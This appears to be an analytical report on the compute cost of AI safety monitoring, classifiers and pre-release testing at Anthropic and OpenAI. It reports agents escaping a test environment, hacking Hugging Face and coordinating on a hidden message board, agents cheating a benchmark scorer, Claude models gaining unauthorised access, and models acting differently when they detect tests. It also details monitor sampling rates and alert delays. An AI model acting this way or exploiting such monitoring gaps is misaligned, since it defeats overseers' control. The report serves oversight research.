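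Weapons screening suits a cascade because most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so a probe can clear about 95% of them. Anthropic can also list the forbidden topics and generate as many labelled examples as it needs. The evidence is usually in the prompt and the answer, often in a single passage.

Even misuse screening gets harder when it covers broader subjects. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry in general, along with the older ones for weapons. According to SC Media, the cybersecurity safeguards use the same two stages, a probe and then a classifier. At first Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company reduced these diversions by about 85% in August by rewriting the constitution with advice from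 experts and retraining the classifier. Requests in areas such as virology still go to the less capable model, because the same work can serve medicine or weapons.

In cybersecurity, the text of a request may not show whether it is harmful. Breaking into a network is a crime or a routine security test depending on who is doing it and whether they have permission. Anthropic handles this uncertainty with a "safety margin", which blocks many requests that are probably harmless. A classifier that used more compute could analyze the request in more detail, but it still couldn't confirm that the user has permission.

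Judging an agent raises the same problem at every step. An agent that deletes a file may be following its instructions or breaking them, so a monitor has to compare the action with the original request and what has happened since. The evidence can be spread over hours of work in which each step looks normal. Monitors that use little compute are weakest on such long records. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and that training on long texts took more than ten times as much compute.

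Both terms that kept Anthropic's overhead low would then rise. Suppose a reviewing model needs half as much compute as the agent, because it has to reason about what the agent did, and a probe that needs no extra compute can rule out only 70% of the work. The reviewer has to check the remaining 30%, so the overhead is 0.30 × 50% = 15%. That is much closer to the roughly 20% that OpenAI reports for its four-layer monitor of its own agents than to the 1% for Anthropic's classifiers.

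## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents: about 20% extra compute

In July 2026, OpenAI models working as agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, along with four unnamed services. The agents had cooperated for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

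OpenAI was already monitoring some of its agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system from March in which GPT-5.4 Thinking read the records of coding agents, including their reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. It read them only after a session ended, so it could not stop an agent partway through a task. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all the training and inference in which models use tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

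Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to work out what had happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then carried out an independent investigation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. METR used AI models to read them and spent roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript.

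### What the 20% covers

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a broader monitoring system and estimated its overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it had decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI therefore extended the requirement to all inference in which Astra uses tools.

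Much of OpenAI's computing falls outside those rules, including pre-training, work without tools and the training of weaker models. The 20% also excludes customers' use of ChatGPT. A spokesperson told The Register that the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats safeguards for customers' use separately from those for research and internal deployment, and the customer safeguards could have a very different overhead.

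Even within a monitored training run, the 20% applies to only part of the compute. Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 70 chip-hours to generate rollouts and 30 for grading and updates, a split similar to that in the measured runs with 14-billion-parameter models. Only the 70 chip-hours are clearly inference by the monitored model. Monitoring them at 20% adds 14 chip-hours, which is 14% of the original run and 12% of the new total. An evaluation has no updates, so nearly all its compute is inference and the full 20% applies.

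eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing other models. That would be too high even for a cluster that ran nothing except monitored inference, where the monitors would take one-sixth of the total.

The 20% is also an average. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads but doesn't give the range. For example, if training accounted for 80% of the monitored inference and had an overhead of 15%, evaluations would need an overhead of 40% to bring the average to 20%. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it measured compute in chip-hours, operations or money. It made the estimate while still expanding the system, so the figure is best read as an early one.

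### How the layers divide the work

The new system is a cascade, like Anthropic's misuse classifiers, but with more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four automated layers, numbered from 0 to 3, followed by people:

- Layer 0 consists of probes that read the agent's internal activity as it works.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reviews whatever the probes flag. It also reviews a random 5% of the activity they do not flag.
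- Layer 2 is an agent that investigates the cases the reviewer passes on.
- Layer 3 is a deeper automated investigation of the cases that still look serious.
- People then decide how to respond.

OpenAI said in August that the probes run on every token the agent writes and that the later stages examine the agent's actions, its reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

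OpenAI can use the random 5% to estimate how much misbehaviour the probes miss. Suppose the probes leave 100,000 sessions unflagged, and the reviewer reads 5,000 of these and finds real misbehaviour in two. That suggests about 40 cases among the 100,000, or 50 if the reviewer catches only 80% of the cases it reads. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for the 40 runs from about 5 to 145. A larger sample would narrow the interval but need more compute.

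The sample is much less useful for catching a particular incident, because a session that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of review. If OpenAI samples each session independently, an agent that misbehaves in 20 such sessions has a 64% chance of having at least one reviewed.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging worrying activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first flags its activity, even if OpenAI meets both targets.

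These deadlines affect how much compute OpenAI needs to keep available, because investigations come in bursts and need free chips when they happen. METR had this problem on a larger scale and repeatedly asked OpenAI for a higher limit, from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million and finally 400 million. Demand during an incident could be much higher than the average overhead of 20%.

False alarms also take staff time. If one person from each of the three teams spends half an hour on every false page, ten false pages a day take 15 hours of staff time. Layers 2 and 3 can save some of that time by ruling out false alarms before they reach anyone.

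### Which escalation rates fit a 20% overhead

OpenAI has not said how much of the 20% goes to each layer, but the design limits the possibilities. Let f be the fraction of activity that the probes flag, measured by the compute used to generate it. Let r be the compute for reviewing some activity divided by the compute for generating it, and D the compute for layers 2 and 3 as a fraction of all monitored inference. If the probes use almost no compute, the overhead is

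e = [f + 0.05(1 − f)] × r + D.

This is the formula for a two-stage cascade with the random sample and the deeper investigations added.

The coding agent in the earlier code review example gives a plausible value of r. It reads 150,000 new tokens and writes 60,000. If reading a token takes 0.4 times as much chip time as writing one, the agent uses 0.4 × 150,000 + 60,000 = 120,000 units of chip time, excluding the time spent rereading its cache. A reviewer of the same size reads all 210,000 tokens and writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, which takes 0.4 × 210,000 + 3,000 = 87,000 units. Dividing 87,000 by 120,000 gives an r of about 0.73. The table shows how much activity the probes would have to flag for the overhead to reach 20%.

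| Compute for a review, relative to generation (r) | Activity flagged if layers 2 and 3 use almost nothing | Activity flagged if layers 2 and 3 use half the overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 16% |
| 0.73 | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 16% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | impossible |

In the example, the probes would flag 9% to 24% of activity, compared with 5.5% of traffic for Anthropic's weapons classifiers. A higher rate would make sense, because a probe can rule out less of an agent's work. But the overhead could be the same if the probes flagged 5% of activity and the reviews used twice as much compute as the agent did.

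With r at 0.73, the random sample alone adds about 3.6% to compute, more than three times the total overhead of Anthropic's classifiers. If a review took more than four times as much compute as the original work, the sample alone would add more than 20%.

Layers 2 and 3 could plausibly use half the overhead even if they handle very few cases. If 1% of activity reached layer 2 and investigating it took five times as much compute as the activity itself, that would add 5%. If 0.1% reached layer 3 and investigating it took 50 times as much, that would add another 5%.

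METR's investigation gives a rough idea of whether such multiples are reasonable. Generating a transcript of 2 million tokens would cost $80 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, and METR spent about four times as much, $300 per transcript. The true multiple could be lower, because the $80 leaves out the cost of the text an agent reads and rereads, and the $300 includes money spent on the message board.

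These calculations combine an overhead figure from August with a system design from late October, and OpenAI may have changed the system in the ten weeks between. The August description mentions probes and increasingly compute-intensive investigators, but not four layers or a random sample. If OpenAI added the sample later, the 24% in the table would have been 28% in August.

The relative size of the models also affects r. If Sol reviews Astra, and Astra uses twice as much compute per token, r falls from 0.73 to about 0.36. The probes could then flag about half of all activity for the same 20% extra compute.

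### Detection and the strength of the reviewer

OpenAI tested three GPT-5.6 models as the reviewer on its own past incidents. Luna, the weakest, detected 20.4% of them, Terra detected 63.4%, and Sol, the strongest, detected 79.6%. OpenAI had tuned the reviewer's instructions for Sol, so the other two might do better with instructions written for them, but this seems unlikely to close the whole 59-point gap between Luna and Sol.

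Whether the stronger reviewer is worth using depends on how much more compute it needs. Terra detects 3.1 times as many incidents as Luna, so it uses less compute per detection if each review takes less than 3.1 times as much compute. Sol uses less compute per detection than Terra only if each review takes less than 1.26 times as much. List prices would be only a rough guide to these compute ratios.

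The next table is based on three assumptions: each step up costs four times as much, which is close to the price gap between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; reviews by Sol account for the whole 20%; and the other models would review the same activity.

| Reviewer | Past incidents detected | Supposed cost of a review (Luna = 1) | Cost per detection (Luna = 1) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
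| Luna | 20.4% | 1 | 1 | 1.25% |
| Terra | 63.4% | 4 | 1.3 | 5% |
| Sol | 79.6% | 16 | 4.1 | 20% |

On these assumptions, most of the detection comes from the first 5% of overhead, and the next 15 points raise the detection rate by 16 percentage points. The extra overhead can still be worthwhile if a missed incident is costly enough. Suppose OpenAI spends $10 million a month on the inference it monitors, so Sol's reviews cost $2 million and Terra's would cost $500,000. If ten incidents a month reach the reviewer, Sol catches about 1.6 more of them than Terra does. The extra $1.5 million is worth spending if a missed incident does more than about $930,000 of damage on average.

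The Hugging Face attack cost far more than that, since OpenAI probably spent at least $4 million on compute to investigate it. Most incidents are presumably much less serious. If one missed incident in ten cost $10 million and the others cost nothing, the average would be $1 million and Sol would roughly break even. If only one in twenty cost that much, Terra would be the better choice.

A weaker reviewer also makes it possible to read everything. With the same fourfold gap and the coding agent from the example, having Terra review all activity would add about 18% to compute, assuming that Sol is as large as the agent. That is close to the overhead of the whole cascade. Terra would detect 63% of incidents, and a cascade with Sol as the reviewer would detect more only if the probes flagged over 79% of them. Luna could read everything for about 4.5% extra compute, but the cascade would detect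 more than Luna even if the probes flagged only 22% of incidents. Whether the cascade is better than a mid-sized reviewer therefore depends on how many incidents the probes flag, which is one reason the random sample is valuable.

Like OpenAI's tests of code review, these tests cover only failures that were already known. The detection rates also need to be read with false-alarm rates, because a reviewer that flagged every session would score 100%. A reviewer with few false alarms would reduce the load on layers 2 and 3, and accounting for that reduction could increase or decrease Sol's advantage.

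### Letting the reviewer reason for longer

A developer can also give the same monitor more time to reason. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper, found that this helped weak monitors. They improved further when they could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and each increase in their compute then brought a larger gain than when they saw only the actions.

Extra reasoning adds little to the cost of reviewing a long record. In the coding example, the reviewer uses 84,000 of its 87,000 units to read the record. Raising its reasoning from 3,000 tokens to 30,000 brings the total to 114,000, an increase of 31%, while switching to a model that costs four times as much would raise the total by 300%. For short texts, extra reasoning can add more than switching models. If the same reviewer were judging a 1,000-token question and a 4,000-token answer, ten times as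 much reasoning would make the review 6.4 times as expensive.

When monitoring agents, a sensible developer would therefore try longer reasoning before trying a larger reviewer. But the December findings don't show that longer reasoning would bring Luna up to Terra's level. They come from evaluations OpenAI set up for the purpose, while the three detection rates come from past incidents, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

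The December paper also found that agents were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. This would keep capability about the same and make misbehaviour easier to detect, but it would use more inference compute in total. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also made the agent easier to monitor.

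A developer that used the first of these methods would improve oversight by using more compute for generation, so its reported monitoring overhead could fall. Suppose monitoring takes 20 units of compute for every 100 units of inference. If longer reasoning raises inference to 130 units and monitoring stays at 20, the overhead drops from 20% to about 15%, although total compute rises from 120 units to 150.

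### The two-week pause in training

The new safeguards also delayed OpenAI's work. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided whether each workload could safely resume. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned frontier run was still on hold, as were many of Astra's workloads. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first.

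According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Other research and work on products continued.

The two-week pause was about as long as the delay that monitoring would add to a 100-day run if the monitors took their chips from that run. At 14 extra chip-hours for every 100, as in the earlier example, the run would take 114 days. A developer with spare chips could avoid the monitoring delay, but spare chips would not have shortened a pause for security work.

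Evaluation accounted for only part of the pause. OpenAI used the time to expand its monitoring, but also to harden its research environments and test them with simulated attacks. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also paused because of Astra, which had no part in the attack, since its safety policy committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the critical level. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a further reason in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

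It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay OpenAI could have avoided by monitoring more of its agents earlier. Better coverage might have revealed the agents' cooperation before the attack, but OpenAI would still have needed to work on isolating its systems. While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. Much of the compute for this work also counts as evaluation, but the 20% includes only the compute used to monitor it.

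## Anthropic's count of its research compute: about 6% for safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September, reports that about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety work from 13 to 20 July 2026. Research compute is what Anthropic uses to develop models rather than to serve customers. It is a much broader denominator than the one in OpenAI's 20%, which compares monitoring with the inference it covers.

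Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The company responded by measuring how much AI research AI itself does, how well its agents are overseen, and how it divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company included compute partly because it is one of the easiest inputs to verify. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company, and expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down.

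### What the 6% and the 12% measure

Safety work accounted for a larger share, about 12%, of the compute used in AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research compute.

The two percentages together set a limit on how much compute AI-driven research used. If AI-driven research used a fraction a of all research compute, the safety work within it used 0.12a. That can't be more than the 0.06 that safety used overall, so a is at most about one half. If a were 25%, AI-driven projects would account for half of the safety compute, and safety's share of the other research would be (0.06 − 0.03)/0.75 = 4%.

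Safety's share may be higher in AI-driven research because people still direct the largest training runs, which are capabilities work. But Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how automated it was. The 26% is a share of work, not compute, so it can't be used as the value of *a*.

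### How Anthropic classified the work

If a project served both safety and capabilities (making models more capable), Anthropic counted it as capabilities research. This rule can greatly reduce the reported safety share. If 6 of every 100 chip-hours went purely to safety and another 10 went to mixed projects, Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6%, while splitting the mixed projects evenly would give 11%.

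Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also recommend erring toward counting work as capabilities research. They want a definition that would still work if companies faced a limit on capabilities compute and had a reason to relabel their projects. They think including some harmless work does less damage than letting work that speeds up AI progress escape the limit. Under Anthropic's rule, a company can't raise its safety share just by finding a safety benefit in a capabilities project.

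Anthropic also left out the classifiers that guard customer traffic. They are clearly evaluation, but they run alongside the service to customers, so they don't belong in a count of research compute. A sample disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) shows how much compute they could take. In it, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute, other research 4%, serving customers 19% and safeguard classifiers 4%. The other research is 4/68, or 5.9%, of all research compute, almost the same as Anthropic's safety share, and the classifiers use as much compute as that other research.

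The 4% for classifiers is only illustrative, and it may be too high. It would add 21% to the compute used to serve customers, whereas Anthropic's weapons classifiers add about 1%. At that rate, the weapons classifiers would take only 0.2% of the company's compute in this example. Classifiers for other subjects, such as cybersecurity, would add to that.

### Why evaluation could take more or less than 6%

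Some safety research, such as studying how models work internally, does not involve evaluating AI outputs. Much of the grading in reinforcement learning is meant to make models more capable, so it counts as capabilities work.

Let v be the fraction of safety compute that goes to evaluation, and k the fraction of the remaining research compute that does. Evaluation's share of research compute is then

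0.06v + 0.94k.

| Evaluation's share of capabilities compute (k) | Result if a quarter of safety compute is evaluation | Result if three-quarters is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 23% |

The overall evaluation share depends much more on capabilities research than on safety research, because capabilities research uses almost 16 times as much compute. Grading took 5% to 13% of the time in the reinforcement learning runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, and 37% of the chip-hours in a run with medical rubrics. If reinforcement learning used half of the capabilities compute, and pre-training, which needs no grader, used the other half, then k, the share of capabilities compute spent on evaluation, would be between 2.5% and about 18%. A safety share of 6% would then be compatible with an overall evaluation share of about 4% to 22%.

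These figures come from small models and leave out code review and capability tests, which would raise k if included. They are too rough to use as an estimate for Anthropic, but they are enough to show that its 6% shouldn't be quoted as the share of compute it uses for checking.

### How few cases reach people

Anthropic reports that about 30,000 of its agents were running at the same time in August 2026. One automated system checks actions before an agent carries them out and can block them. Another reads transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, and reviews of code changes.

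The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. The first system blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000 actions, or about 4,800 a week. The second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached people.

People therefore saw about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. If the 30,000 agents worked around the clock, they worked about 5 million hours a week, so one case reached a person for every 100,000 hours of agent work, which is more than 11 years of nonstop work by a single agent.

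Reading the 100,000 transcripts the system flags each week would take 25,000 hours at 15 minutes each, the working time of 625 people. At $100 an hour, this would cost $2.5 million a week. A language model could do a first review for much less. The coding agent from the earlier examples leaves a record of 210,000 tokens. At the list prices of Claude Fable 5.2, reading that record and writing 3,000 tokens of reasoning costs $1.80, so reviewing 100,000 such records would cost $180,000.

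More compute can therefore help choose which 50 cases people see, but it doesn't give them time to see more. Suppose one flagged transcript in 1,000 shows something serious. There would then be 100 serious cases a week, and even a perfect ranking would leave half of them to the automated systems. Making the first stage more sensitive would only lengthen the queue. Anthropic may not have this many serious cases, and the number people see may depend on how many need attention rather than how many people have time to review. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged work, as OpenAI does, helps distinguish between these explanations.

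*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes metrics on automated AI research. It defines "oversight demand" as the amount of oversight the research needs, and the "oversight gap" as the difference between that demand and the oversight achieved. Automation can widen the gap by producing more experiments and code to review. It can also free researchers' time for oversight, but a company may use that time to advance capabilities instead. Even a company with enough people and tools for oversight may decide that using them isn't worth it.

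Demand for review has grown quickly at Anthropic. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The report warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review was already the constraint and cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole job can get. If review takes a fifth of the time needed for a change, speeding up everything else can make the work at most five times as fast. This gives a company in a hurry a strong reason to cut back on human review.

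Automated review can take over part of the job. Anthropic found that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Automated checks can also beat people at repetitive approvals. In a trial of Anthropic's coding tool with 1,053 paid testers, described in Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. Users approve 97% of the requests they see, so many probably click through without reading. Investigating one of 50 selected cases is a very different job, and this result doesn't show that software would do it better.

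### Spending and protection

The same share of compute can provide very different amounts of protection. Anthropic warns that a more efficient safeguard lowers the share that goes to safety without lowering the protection. Suppose a laboratory uses 6 of every 100 units of research compute for safety, including 2 for a monitor. If it makes the monitor 20 times as efficient and moves the freed compute to capabilities research, its safety share falls from 6% to 4.1%, although the monitor catches as much as before. Anthropic's weapons classifiers became more than 20 times as efficient, while testers found fewer flaws in them.

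Protection can also fall while spending stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in new models. If a monitor catches 80% of incidents with one model and 60% with its successor, twice as many get through, even if the monitor uses the same compute.

Compute is also a poor measure of effort, because safety research usually needs less of it than frontier training does. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, compared with 23% for two researchers who worked for about a week. The result didn't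 transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents used about $18,000 of compute. If a laboratory spent $100 million a week on research compute, the whole project would add less than 0.02 percentage points to one week's safety share, and a dozen such projects would add only about 0.2 points.

Anthropic also warns that one week can't show a trend. The share depends on what else is running. If a laboratory uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for capabilities, then pauses a training run that uses 47 of the 94, safety's share rises from 6% to about 11% with no extra safety work.

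On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made over the following month. The 6% comes from a week in July before those changes, so it can't reflect them, but the August oversight figures may. The two sets of numbers therefore shouldn't be read as describing the same system.

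Chan and colleagues had proposed that companies track how they distribute their compute, but mainly as a sign of how far AI research has been automated. To compare progress in safety with progress in capabilities, they suggest other measures, such as staff surveys, researcher headcount and tests of how well AI does each kind of research. They argue that no single metric is enough and that using several lets each make up for weaknesses in the others.

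For oversight, Chan and colleagues recommend counting incidents in which AI systems subvert controls. Reports of misbehaviour provide some of this information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around limits on its access to data. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, but such a count includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Chan and colleagues also recommend retrospective studies of how well oversight worked, which would come closer to measuring protection. They expect these studies to take the most effort of all the oversight metrics they suggest to companies.

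## Tests before release and what they cost

Testing a finished model takes the same amount of compute whether it later has a thousand users or a billion, whereas the compute for monitoring grows with the amount of work the model does.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models as agents on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. An evaluation averaged $13 on the cheapest benchmark, which tests scientific data analysis, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents navigate live websites. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected that run to cost about $20,000.

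*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists the cost of each run on seven of these benchmarks. Testing a typical agent once on all seven costs about $800. The most expensive runs, one from each benchmark, total $7,630.

Newer models cost more to test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines about ten benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. According to The Decoder, running the full index cost $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, whose price per token was twice as high.

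Even the larger bill is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Developers rarely publish that cost, but if it were $100 million, a $9,940 run would add 0.01%. Running the index on 50 versions during development would cost $497,000, or 0.5%.

Monitoring soon costs more than a fixed expense of that size. At the list prices of Claude Fable 5.2, the average exchange in Anthropic's traffic sample would cost about $0.18. Classifiers that add 1% to that would cost $0.0018 per exchange, or $497,000 over about 280 million exchanges.

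### What makes a test expensive

Testing agents costs more than testing chatbots mainly because the tasks are longer. An agent rereads its record at every step, and the cost of this accumulates even with caching. Artificial Analysis estimates that Anthropic's cut in the price of cached tokens, from $1 to $0.25 per million, saves about $1.40 per index task with Claude Fable 5.1. That implies about 1.9 million cached tokens per task.

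Benchmarks also have to get harder as models improve. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on the version of the index in use at the start of September 2026. On a later version with harder agent tasks, Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26, although both had the same score.

The budget for each attempt matters as much as the length of the task. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons. A full index run took 13.1 million output tokens at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million, the output alone would cost $655 at the lowest setting and $7,185 at the highest. The score rose from 58 to 66 between those settings, but the second-highest setting scored 65, and the last step up raised the cost per task by 38%.

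A customer choosing a model could reasonably stop at 65. A developer testing whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack should use the highest setting, because an attacker may be willing to pay for it. However, higher reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues.

Cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls its steps. Running the Online Mind2Web benchmark cost $171 for GPT-5 with one scaffold and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 with another, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

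Someone then has to check that the scores measure what they appear to measure. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the transcripts and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. They also found that one scaffold's instructions contained test questions, so they threw out its results after paying for the runs. Having Claude Fable 5.2 read all 2.5 billion tokens of their logs would cost about $20,000, half as much as the tests.

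Agents can do much more to cheat on a test than look up answers. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of agents' attempts to fool the automated scorer of ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Developers therefore need to monitor models during tests as well as in use, which adds to the cost of testing.

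### How many runs a result needs

Chance affects every success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p, and each of n runs is independent, the standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Kapoor and colleagues tested each combination of model and scaffold only once per benchmark. With one run on a 50-task benchmark, a score of 50% has a standard error of 7.1 points. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that, or 14 points either way.

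Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, three times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59.1% of these 198 runs, so

SE = √(0.591 × 0.409/198) = 0.035,

and the margin is 6.8 points. To reduce it to 2 points, the number of runs would have to be

n = 1.96² × 0.591 × 0.409/0.02² ≈ 2,320,

or about 35 runs of each task. If each run cost the index average of $3.26, the bill would rise from about $650 to $7,500. Halving the margin again would take four times as many runs.

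Repeating the same 66 tasks has a further drawback: it shows precisely how well the model does on those tasks, but not how well it would do on others like them. Suppose half the variation in results comes from differences in difficulty between tasks and half from luck within each task. With a success rate of 60%, each half is 0.12. For m tasks run k times each, the standard error for new tasks of the same kind is

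SE = √(0.12/m + 0.12/(mk)).

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error for new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 3 | 198 | 4.9 points |
| 66 | 35 | 2,310 | 4.3 points |
| 770 | 3 | 2,310 | 1.4 points |

Nearly twelve times as much compute therefore adds little precision if it all goes to repeating the same tasks. It is much better used on additional tasks, although people may need a long time to write them.

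Developers can save compute if they only want to know which agent is better. A task that nearly every agent passes, or nearly every agent fails, does little to distinguish between them. Ndzomga suggests using only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. In the hardest test of this approach, with agents built on an unfamiliar scaffold, the best way of selecting tasks still ranked 90% of agent pairs correctly.

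Actual scores were harder to predict from a subset of tasks than rankings were. The best method explained 90% of the variation in full scores under the easiest conditions, but only 54% when it selected tasks using a random 80% of the agents and predicted the scores of the rest. So a subset is good enough for a ranking, but not for showing that a model's failure rate is below a safety limit.

Testers can also save compute by predicting from an attempt's early steps whether it will succeed, then stopping it. *EarlyEval* (2026) tested this on three agent benchmarks and found that it substantially reduced token use while preserving success rates and rankings. The savings matter most to teams that test often. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a benchmark of software problems that include images, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model in the paper, so 36 passes would cost about $80,000.

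### Rare failures and simulated deployment

Benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds at a chosen set of tasks. Safety testers also have to look for failures nobody anticipated, some of which are rare. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the work into fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring probably uses the most compute over a model's life, since it adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers and continues for as long as the model runs.

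Simulated deployment can probably use more compute than any other test OpenAI can run before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains the method. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes its final response and has the new model write another. It then searches the new responses for bad behaviour and estimates how often each kind will occur after release. OpenAI can test more situations by replaying more conversations, so coverage depends on compute rather than on the staff time needed to write new tests.

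OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from several versions of GPT-5. Its estimates of failure rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so it might have estimated 15 or 7 for a failure that occurred 10 times in 100,000 responses. The largest errors were about ten times worse. When a behaviour's frequency changed substantially after release, the simulation predicted the new rate better than OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did.

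Simulated conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations, but it labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost every time. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could therefore pass the traditional evaluations and still misbehave in use.

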